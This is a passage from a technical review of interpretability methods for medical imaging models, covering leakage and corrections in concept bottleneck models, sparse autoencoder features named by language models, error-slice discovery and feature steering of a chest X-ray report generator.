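Corrections like this can help a great deal. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) trained CBMs on mammograms and lung CT scans with concept labels for only 10% of the patients, then replaced every wrong concept prediction with the true label. The AUROC for the diagnosis rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications, and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. The gain for nodules may be so large because radiologists' ratings supplied both the concept labels and the diagnosis. The test was also favourable because it assumed that someone already knew which predictions were wrong.

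In other models, a correction makes little difference. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) used eight concepts and nodule size to predict whether lung nodules were malignant. Moving a concept from a low value to a high one changed the estimated risk by an average of at most 7 percentage points. Size alone did as well as the full model on patients from another hospital, with an AUROC of 0.73.

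### When a score contains more than its concept

A correction can also make the diagnosis worse, even when the clinician is right about the finding. The usual explanation is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. With $y$ for the diagnosis, there is leakage between concepts when

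$$I(\hat{c}_i;c_j)>I(c_i;c_j)$$

and leakage from a concept to the task when

$$I(\hat{c}_i;y)>I(c_i;y)$$

For example, a score for shadowing leaks between concepts if it reveals more about whether the margin is spiculated than the shadowing itself does. It leaks to the task if it reveals more about whether the mass is cancer than the shadowing does.

An extreme invented example shows how a correct edit can make the diagnosis wrong. Half of a set of breast masses are cancers, and shadowing is equally common in cancers and benign masses, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The model nevertheless scores shadowing at 0.8 for every cancer and 0.2 for every benign mass, whether or not there is any shadowing. The final layer learns a weight of +6 for this score and a constant of −3, which gives each cancer a predicted probability of 0.86. When a radiologist looks at a cancer without shadowing and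 correctly changes the score from 0.8 to 0, the predicted probability drops to 0.05, because the edit removes the only information the model was using to make the diagnosis.

Leakage is usually milder than this, because training penalises wrong concept scores. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a real case from veterinary medicine, in a model that detects pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Across twelve test images, the model labelled six of eleven noses "extended V" when the annotators had marked all six "shallow U". It classified all six animals as pain-free, and the wrong label counted towards that classification. The model had learned some visual sign of a pain-free animal and attached it to the wrong name, an error that its accuracy at detecting pain would not have revealed.

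*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores for both forms of leakage. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the one for leakage to the task as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y)}{H(y)}-\frac{I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone looks at the concepts, and a negative result counts as 0. The invented shadowing score has a CTL of 1, the maximum, because it removes all of that uncertainty and real shadowing removes none. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure for the whole model: how far its accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts.

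### Restricting what the scores contain

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from the training objective of CBMs. The objective rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise the score for containing other information. In principle, the internal value behind a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

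They tested this on five datasets of objects, animals and birds, none of them medical. They left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much the concept layer still revealed about them. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, the concept layer of a standard CBM removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about an omitted attribute, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network. On bird photographs the figure was 3.8% for both, so the bottleneck did not reduce the leakage there.

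To prevent leakage, the minimal CBM adds a penalty that pushes the value behind each score towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. If every image with a given concept gets almost the same value, that value can carry little other information about the image. With the strongest penalty, the leakage on MPI3D disappeared, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Most of the standard model's accuracy had therefore come from information outside its concepts. On birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the errors of standard CBMs, and minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that accuracy rose steadily as more concept groups were corrected.

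Moreau and colleagues instead put the leakage measure into the training loss. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image and a text together. It also replaces the single weight for each concept in the final layer with a learned curve, so that the final layer has less need for extra information in the scores. They tested it on news articles, two text-only collections and birds, again without medical images. On news articles with photographs, Moreau and colleagues compared it with other CBMs built on the same version of CLIP:

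| Model | Accuracy | Leakage to the task (CTL) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without concepts | 98.5% | n/a |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 |
| CBM with separately trained parts | 97.3% | 0.027 |

The effect was visible in the scores for "athletic performance". Early in training, these scores differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept is no more relevant to one subject than another. Later in training, the differences had nearly vanished. Of the four CBMs, only f-CBM also kept improving in accuracy as concepts were corrected, while CT-CBM became less accurate.

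These results have two limitations. The "true" concept values came from other models' similarity scores, so the corrections were not human judgements. On birds, with a larger version of CLIP, f-CBM leaked more than the CBM with separately trained parts (0.045 against 0.025), although it was more accurate (85.3% against 72.3%).

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, starting from the accuracy that minimal CBMs lose. He argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will miss things that matter. He tested two models that had only 22 concepts for distinguishing 200 bird species. One was a CBM trained to limit leakage, and the other was a hybrid with 500 extra, unnamed values alongside the concept scores. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the CBM 47.6%, though their concept scores were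 about equally accurate.

The hybrid could still be corrected because its training included an additional loss that measures its error after all the concept scores have been replaced with the true values. Large hybrids trained without that loss barely responded to corrections. The hybrid trained with it also used the concepts much as the stricter model did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the stricter model trained from different random starting points.

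Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concept list misses and is stored separately from the values that a correction overwrites. The invented shadowing score fails the second condition because the extra information is stored in the same number that a correction overwrites.

This is a good argument against demanding zero leakage. A model that gets more than half the species wrong is of little use, however clear its reasons. But about 26 points of the hybrid's accuracy came with unnamed values, which a user cannot inspect or correct. Whether the trade is worthwhile in medicine depends on the concept list. For the BI-RADS findings in the previous section, a strict bottleneck lowered AUROC by less than two points, so leakage could add little.

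### Correcting only some of the findings

The additional loss tests the model with every concept corrected, but a busy radiologist may correct only one or two. This can backfire even without leakage, if two of the model's errors had been cancelling each other out. Take an invented cancer with a spiculated margin and no shadowing, and the same weights as in the original breast-ultrasound example:

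| Scores used | Spiculated margin | Posterior shadowing | Circumscribed margin | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Shadowing corrected | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| All corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

The model underestimated the spikes and overestimated the shadowing. Correcting only the shadowing makes the cancer look less likely.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often correcting concepts by hand increases a model's error, using simulated data and bird photographs, not medical images. For the birds, they trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted a correction as harmful if it left the average error across all the images higher than with no corrections.

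Models trained with the additional loss did better once all 50 concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of correction orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues then added a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error. This reduced the share to 51.4% and barely affected accuracy (78.2% before, 78.1% after). Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of the relevant information.

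They also proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm however close a model comes to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage. The conditions describe what information the model stores and where, but the harm depends on how the final layer uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga had acknowledged that limitation in his own paper.

### Less harm can mean less help

A model that ignores corrections would never be harmed by them, so low harm is not enough. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore count harm and benefit separately:

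$$\text{loss after}=\text{loss before}+\mathcal{H}-\mathcal{G}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. $\mathcal{H}$ is the average harm from corrections that raise the loss, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the average gain from corrections that lower it. In the table above, correcting the shadowing alone raises the loss from 0.72 to 1.28, a harm of 0.56.

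When Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment, they found that the new loss from Verghese and colleagues again reduced the harm from corrections for all 80 concept lists. But for all 80, it also made the predictions worse before any correction, and a worse starting point makes later corrections look less harmful. Lai and colleagues could match the reduction in harm by taking a model without the new loss and shrinking its response to each correction, typically to about 13% of the original size. That model also had a lower loss throughout.

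Their main experiment did use medical images, from three collections of breast ultrasounds in which a radiologist and a sonographer had labelled six groups of BI-RADS findings. They trained one model to minimise the average loss over the possible corrections of an image, and another to minimise the worst loss. They gave both models the same uncorrected prediction to isolate the response to corrections. The table shows the effect of worst-case training when the training and test images came from the same collection.

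| Collection | Reduction in harm | Reduction in useful gain | Increase in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

Worst-case training lost about twice as much benefit as it prevented harm. The direction was the same in all 21 combinations of training and test collections, but the combinations share images and models, so they are not independent. The models were poor at recognising the findings. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate for every group. A separate test on 146 cases found an effect in the same direction but was inconclusive. In one comparison, starting from the other model's prediction reversed the result. The study is stronger evidence that harm alone is a misleading measure than that one way of training is better.

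### A diagnosis from six probabilities

One response to leakage is to compute the diagnosis only from findings that a clinician can correct. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) built a model for lung nodules on CT that estimates six concept probabilities: spiculation, margin, sphericity, lobulation, subtlety (how conspicuous the nodule is) and texture. A logistic regression on those six numbers gives the probability of malignancy, so a clinician who overwrites all six determines the result. The model's AUROC was 0.84, measured against radiologists' ratings of malignancy.

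This guarantee does not cover what the six numbers mean. The average correlation between the concept probabilities and the radiologists' ratings was only 0.40. *TRACE* (2026), a CBM for following brain tumours on MRI, has a similar guarantee and acknowledges that its internal representations of the concepts may still carry extra information. However, if a clinician corrects the tumour's volume, the model also recalculates the percentage change and the indicators of progression that depend on it.

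When Parveen and Zia replaced the lung model's concept probabilities with the radiologists' ratings, one at a time in random order, the model's mean AUROC rose to 0.893 after five replacements and then fell to 0.890 after the sixth. The improvement was steady in only 7 of 15 training runs. For one of the five groups of test patients, the radiologists' ratings gave worse results than the model's own scores in all three runs, and in one of those runs the AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.856. Parveen and Zia did not find the cause, but suggest either leakage or unusual ratings in that group.

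The model has another guarantee. It divides the CT slice into 64 patches and closes about two-thirds of them, and once that selection is fixed, nothing in the closed patches can affect the diagnosis. Parveen and Zia confirmed this by filling the closed patches with noise, which never changed the output. But the selection itself depends on the image. In an earlier version, replacing the closed patches with air caused the model to reopen all of them. The selection also doesn't explain the diagnosis, because a model trained on shuffled labels chose nearly the same patches. The open patches mostly show where the nodule is, which the model learned from nodule outlines supplied in training.

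### Checking whether corrections can be trusted

A developer or hospital can test a particular model in several ways before relying on corrections.

1. Overwrite a score and see whether the diagnosis changes. In MedCBR it would not. If the model has unnamed values alongside its concepts, measure how much accuracy depends on them.
2. Compare each concept score with expert labels for patients who were not in the training data. In one of the models that Tushar and colleagues built, the concept scores explained up to 98% of the variation in radiologists' ratings on the training nodules, but at most 24% on others.
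3. Measure leakage separately for each concept, since a high value is a warning against overwriting that score. The choice of measure matters. Parveen and Zia found that more than half of a standard leakage score (its squared value) reflected how poorly the model recognised the concepts.
4. Correct a few findings at a time, and report the harm, the useful gain and the loss before and after. The choice of findings affects the result, so it should match what clinicians would do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), for example, asks people to check the concepts most likely to change the prediction.
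5. Repeat the test with the concept labels shuffled, as in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). If meaningless corrections help as much as real ones, the improvement has nothing to do with what the concepts mean.
6. Test the model on images from another hospital, with clinicians making the corrections themselves. Ma and Gilhuijs, Lai and colleagues and Parveen and Zia all used labels recorded in advance. In practice a clinician has to notice the error first, and may be wrong about the finding. For some findings, such as atelectasis in Fytas and colleagues' study, even experts may not agree on what the corrected value should be.

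## Naming what a trained model has learned

A concept bottleneck model is trained with a list of named concepts that its developers choose beforehand. Most medical image models have no such list. Their internal values are unlabelled numbers, so anyone who wants to know what a model has learned has to attach words to those numbers after training. A researcher can start from a phrase and measure how the model responds to it, or start from a pattern inside the model and look for a phrase that describes it.

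### Testing a classifier with sentences

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept vectors made from example images, like those in post-hoc concept bottleneck models. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses sentences instead, to avoid collecting images for every concept.

A contrastive model can turn a sentence into a vector $\mathbf{l}$, but the classifier under study has a vector space of its own. Nicolson and colleagues therefore trained two linear maps, $A$ from the contrastive model's space to the classifier's and $B$ in the other direction. They passed images through both models. If an image has the vector $\mathbf{v}$ in the contrastive model and $\mathbf{u}$ in the classifier, the main loss is

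$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\lVert A\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\lVert B\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$$

Sentences have no $\mathbf{u}$, because the classifier does not accept text. A second loss brings them in by requiring every vector to return to its starting point after a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\lVert AB\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}\rVert+\lVert BA\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}\rVert+\lVert BA\mathbf{l}-\mathbf{l}\rVert$$

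After training, $\mathbf{c}=A\mathbf{l}$ is the sentence's direction inside the classifier. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the sentence is the rate at which the class score $y_k$ changes as $\mathbf{u}$ moves in that direction:

$$S_k=\nabla_{\mathbf{u}}\,y_k\cdot\mathbf{c}=\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

The second equality holds when $\mathbf{u}$ is the input to the classifier's final linear layer, whose weights for class $k$ are $\mathbf{w}_k$. Suppose a classifier has only two internal values and computes its atelectasis score as twice the first minus the second. A sentence that maps to (0.6, 0.2) has a sensitivity of 1.0, and one that maps to (0.1, 0.7) has a sensitivity of −0.5. No image appears in the formula, so the sensitivity describes the classifier in general and cannot explain its diagnosis of a particular patient.

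To test whether the method could reveal a fault, Nicolson and colleagues trained two classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. One used the standard training set. For the other, they removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with atelectasis had one. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their sensitivity for atelectasis and read the top 50.

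| | Standard classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences about support devices | 13 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Top sentences related to atelectasis | 28 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| AUROC for atelectasis on the standard test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The highest-ranked sentence for the biased classifier was "ET and NG tubes positioned appropriately", which describes a breathing tube and a feeding tube. On a test set with the same bias, this classifier's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.81, so someone checking only accuracy could have missed the fault.

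The 13 device sentences for the standard classifier are harder to interpret. This classifier may rely on devices too, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that errors in the map $A$ or noise in the gradient could put irrelevant sentences near the top. Some sentences mention both a device and atelectasis, including one in the top five about a new catheter and improved atelectasis. The experimenters also knew which bias to look for. A competition on everyday photographs was a better test of finding unknown faults, because the organisers had hidden faults in the classifiers. TextCAVs helped to identify all four of the secret ones.

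### Naming single neurons

A researcher can also work in the other direction, taking one neuron (a single value in one of the model's layers) and looking for the word that fits it. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that interpret mammograms in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*. They used a contrastive model trained on mammography to score a set of images against 763 concepts, then labelled each neuron with the concept whose scores rose and fell with its activation across the images. Two radiologists helped draw up the list of concepts, and about half of it was ordinary words for things such as colours and objects.

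Networks trained on mammograms matched more of the clinical concepts than networks trained on other images. Further training for a specific task strengthened some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, but could weaken others, such as those related to breast density. However, the method can only find concepts on the list, and it gives each neuron one name even though the neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

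Neurons respond to unrelated things partly because a model can learn more concepts than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the model's vector space. The directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other because any one image contains only a few of the concepts. If the hypothesis is right, directions are better candidates for naming than neurons.

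### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the model and produces a much longer list of activations $\mathbf{z}$, one for each feature. Its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

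ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activation, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. For example, suppose the SAE has three possible directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the vector (3, 4) as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single direction that fits the whole vector.

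The penalty also shrinks the activations that the SAE needs. Many newer SAEs instead set the number of active features directly. The BatchTopK rule takes a batch of $B$ inputs, keeps the $kB$ largest activations and sets the rest to 0. On average, $k$ features are active for each input, but a complicated input can have more than a simple one.

Developers also have to decide how many features to allow. With too many, one useful feature may split into several narrow ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the vector several times with groups of increasing size:

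$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the vector rebuilt from only the first $m$ features, and $M$ might contain the sizes 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192. Because the first 128 features must rebuild the vector reasonably well on their own, they tend to represent broad, common properties, while later features represent the details. The extra term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, takes features that have stopped activating and trains them to account for the remaining error.

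Nothing in these losses refers to medicine or language. An SAE can meet its objective with features that no clinician would recognise, so the features' names need separate testing.

### Automatic naming and its score

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. Researchers usually show a language model some examples that activate a feature strongly and some that do not activate it, and ask for a short description of the difference. In a second query, they give the language model the description and new examples, and ask it to predict which examples activate the feature.

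Researchers can score the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) with recall (the share of real activations that the model predicted):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 200 examples activate a feature and that the model picks 120, of which 90 are right. The precision is 0.75, the recall is 0.90 and the F1 is 0.82. Tossing a coin would give an F1 of about 0.5. A description vague enough to fit every example would score higher, at 0.67, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1.

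### Names for features in MAIRA-2

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied this method to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features, an average of 256 of them active at a time, on vectors from the middle of MAIRA-2's residual stream. GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples and tested the name on 200 others.

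Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too general. Since a description that fits everything can reach an F1 of 0.67, many of the features between 0.5 and 0.75 may have names too vague to be useful. The most common feature was active at 99.3% of text positions and had an F1 of 0.40.

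The best names included chest tube placement or removal, a twisted or calcified aorta, and raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high). Some were more specific than the standard labels for chest X-rays. Others concerned writing style, such as one for the word "however" with an F1 of 0.93. Some names were repetitive, as when GPT-4o named one feature "Presence of atelectasis in imaging findings" and another "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis".

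GPT-4o named these features from text alone. Bouzid and colleagues doubted that it could interpret X-rays reliably, so they replaced each image with a placeholder. To train the SAE, they kept only the last of the 1,369 tokens that represent each image. A feature named for pleural effusion might respond to fluid on the X-ray, to the words for it, or to both, and a high F1 does not show which. Giving GPT-4o the findings section as a description of the image did not increase the number of well-named features, although many of the examples already contained part of that section.

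The results may also underestimate what the method can find. Bouzid and colleagues discovered that they had reversed the order of the nested groups, putting the largest first, which seems to have made the features slightly harder to interpret.

They then used the named features to steer MAIRA-2, with mixed success. Steering does not require named features. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) selects features by their measured effect on errors in reports.

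### Naming features from images

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used images to name features. It trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the image vectors of MedCLIP, a contrastive model for chest X-rays. For each feature, MedGemma described what the most strongly activating X-rays had in common. It then had to pick out the activating images from a set in which half activated the feature, so guessing would be right half the time.

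Renzulli and colleagues found 21 different descriptions of features with an accuracy above 70%, compared with two when they described the raw values of MedCLIP's vectors. The counts are not directly comparable because there are only 512 raw values, but the features' accuracies were also more concentrated at the high end. Accuracy dropped when the team shuffled the descriptions among the features, so the descriptions contained some information about the images.

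Even the most accurate name, "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema", reached 82% accuracy and combined three findings. Several others were variations on pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Because MedGemma both wrote and tested the descriptions, a consistent mistake could go unnoticed. If it always mistook one kind of opacity for another, it could misname a feature and still choose the right images.

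Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from BiomedParse, an image encoder built for medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one.

The first test measured how much useful information a few features retained. With the full vectors, classifiers for tasks such as recognising anatomy had an AUROC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3. With ten features, they reached 87.8% and 82.4% of those values, or AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. These percentages overstate how much information the ten features retained, because random scoring, with an AUROC of 0.5, would already reach about 55%.

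As a control, the team trained SAEs on a version of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of these SAEs reconstructed their input vectors almost as accurately as those trained on the real encoder, accounting for up to 91.5% of the variation. However, classifiers based on their features had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.65. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's internal state accurately even when its features aren't meaningful.

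For the naming test, Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 features of each encoder whose most strongly activating images showed the most consistent anatomy. MedGemma 27B wrote a description of each feature from five images and details such as the type of scan, the body parts shown and the patient's age and sex. A separate instance of the model then ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features, by how well they fitted the five images.

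| Encoder | Right description ranked first | Ranked second | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 83 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1.26 |
| BiomedParse | 70 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 1.48 |
| Guessing | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 3.00 |

This test is easier than the one for MAIRA-2. The judge saw the same images that the description was based on, so the result does not show whether the description would predict activation on new ones. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so a broad description such as "abdominal CT" could be chosen simply because the alternatives described other parts of the body. The 100 features tested were the most promising of the more than 3,500 in each SAE whose anatomy was more consistent than chance would produce. No clinician checked the names.

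The names covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and demographics. The scans contained no pathological cases, so the study provides no evidence that the method can find or name signs of disease.

Wesp and colleagues also tried using the names to search for images. A language model selected the features whose names matched a request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient, and the researchers then searched for images with similar activations. With DINOv3, the search found abdominal CT images, but with BiomedParse it found chest images. BiomedParse's medical training had not made its features easier to name or search.

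### Building reports and diagnoses from features

Once features have names, a system can use those names to write its output. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Rad, an early attempt to do this. SAE-Rad starts with Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder that produces one summary vector per image.

1. An SAE breaks the summary vector up into a few active features out of 49,152.
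2. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each feature from the radiologists' reports on the images that activate it most.
3. For a new X-ray, the system looks up the names of the active features.
4. The language model turns those names into a report, without access to the image.

RadFact measures how far the sentences in a generated report and a radiologist's report support each other. SAE-Rad's reports had a RadFact F1 of 37.2, compared with 36.9 for CheXagent, a vision-language model trained on over a million scans, and 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image. MAIRA-2 scored much higher, at 50.4. A radiologist who reviewed 30 reports, including some from SAE-Rad, found clinically significant errors about half as often in SAE-Rad's sentences, but one reader and 165 sentences are too few for a firm comparison.

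Unlike MAIRA-2's features, SAE-Rad's depend only on the image. Their names still come from reports, so a feature for one finding could be named after another that often accompanies it. Abdulaal and colleagues checked this for two features, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, by changing each feature's activation and having an image generator draw the result. The heart grew or shrank and the pacemaker appeared or vanished, as the names implied. These results support the two names, but calling the whole framework "verifiably faithful", as the team does, would require similar evidence for the other features and for the language model's final wording.

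In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) aim to explain diagnoses in the same way. They trained a classifier for five chest X-ray findings and then used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict one set of internal values from another. Here, the transcoders predicted the classifier's internal vector from a pair of vectors, one for the image and one for its report. One hundred transcoders with 15,000 features each produced 1.5 million candidates, and the team kept about 5,000 as "patterns". A linear classifier computes each diagnosis from 20 to 50 of these patterns.

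Tang and colleagues have sorted the patterns into groups such as cardiac and pleural but have not yet named them. They plan to have a language model describe the patterns and a radiologist check the explanations. They report an average accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier but describe the pattern-based version only as "competitive".

A more serious problem is that the transcoders received the text of the same reports that the diagnostic labels came from. A pattern might therefore respond to the words "pleural effusion" instead of fluid on the image, but a doctor diagnosing a new X-ray has no report yet.

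### Describing a classifier's errors and repairing them

A developer may care more about when a model fails than about everything it has learned. An error slice is a group of images that have something in common and on which a classifier does unusually badly. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses radiology reports to find error slices, describes them in words and retrains part of the classifier. For a disease such as pneumothorax, the method has five steps.

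1. A learned map converts the classifier's image vectors into the space of a contrastive model, like $B$ in TextCAVs.
2. The average vector of the patients the classifier missed is subtracted from the average vector of those it recognised. The difference points towards whatever the recognised patients had in common.
3. A search finds the 100 report sentences closest to that direction.
4. GPT-4o reads the sentences and proposes hypotheses, such as "the classifier relies on chest tubes", with several sentences for testing each one.
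5. The similarity between each image and the test sentences determines whether the image counts as having the property. If the error rate among images without it is at least 10% higher than for the disease as a whole, they form an error slice.

A classifier tested on an X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recognised about 98% of pneumothorax patients with chest tubes but only 31% of those without. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the classifier worked better on patients whose condition was already known than on those who still needed a diagnosis.

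To repair the classifier, LADDER uses the similarity scores as substitute labels. For each hypothesis, it builds a set of images balanced between those with and without the property, and retrains only the final layer on that set. The result is one final layer per hypothesis, and each new image goes to the layer whose hypothesis fits it best. The table shows what share of patients in the weakest group the classifier recognised before and after the repair, and the best result from five other methods of reducing bias.

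| Weakest group | Before | Best other method | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without a chest tube (NIH) | 60.3% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| Breast cancer without calcifications (RSNA) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% |
| Abnormal mammogram without calcifications (VinDr) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

The starting figure for pneumothorax is higher than 31%, probably because the earlier analysis used LADDER's own similarity scores to identify which patients had a tube. All the patients in these groups had the disease or abnormality, so the table does not show whether the repaired classifiers produce more false alarms.

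The approach also works on other kinds of text. When GPT-4o received the data stored with each mammogram instead of reports, it identified an accuracy gap of 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. But LADDER can only find a problem that is reflected in the text. On chest X-rays, it did worse with descriptions written by other models than with radiologists' reports. Ghosh and colleagues expect clinicians to confirm each suspected bias before anyone retrains the classifier.

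Later work has focused on finding errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose patterns of failure and a vision-language model to check them in particular regions of non-medical images. For chest X-rays, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) groups test cases by their images, reports and stored data. It then identifies words that are more common in a group of errors than in correctly classified cases with the same label, but does not repair the classifier.

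They tested it by planting three faults in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR. Precision in the table is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical cases that had the planted problem. Affected cases made up 20% of each test set.

| Planted fault | Distinctive words | Precision, images only | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices linked to the absence of pneumothorax | "tube", "line" | 0.57 | 0.64 (images and stored data) |
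| Few side views of enlarged hearts in training | "lateral" | 0.62 | 0.91 (stored data only) |
| Wrong labels on some frontal views | "portable" | 0.67 | 0.74 (reports and stored data) |

The stored data include the view, which explains the high score for side views. For the wrong labels, taking all the classifier's errors together gave a precision of 0.67, so grouping by images added nothing.

The classifier's fault came from incorrect labels on frontal X-rays in its training data. The word "portable" was a useful clue because portable X-rays are frontal views, but a developer who took it literally might collect more portable X-rays for training instead of correcting the existing labels.

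## Steering report writing through named internal features

Researchers can steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its internal state while it writes a report. This should have the same effect as making the feature more active, and it changes the output without retraining the model. Steering also tests whether the feature's name is accurate. If a feature is correctly named "pleural effusion", strengthening it should add that finding to the report and change nothing else.

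### Pushing one feature at a time

The simplest edit is

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a token's vector in the residual stream, $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's column in the SAE's decoder, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Suppose $\mathbf{h}$ is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{d}$ is (0.6, 0.8), so that $\mathbf{h}$ is 5 times $\mathbf{d}$. An $\alpha$ of 10 makes it 15 times $\mathbf{d}$, and an $\alpha$ of −10 makes it −5 times $\mathbf{d}$. SAE activations are never negative, so a strong negative push does more than switch the feature off.

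Bouzid and colleagues tried this on MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-generation model, whose features GPT-4o had named. They added the vector in the middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the report, each time the model produced a new token. They tried eight strengths from 1 to 100 and chose 10 and −10, which changed the reports noticeably but kept them recognisable as ordinary reports.

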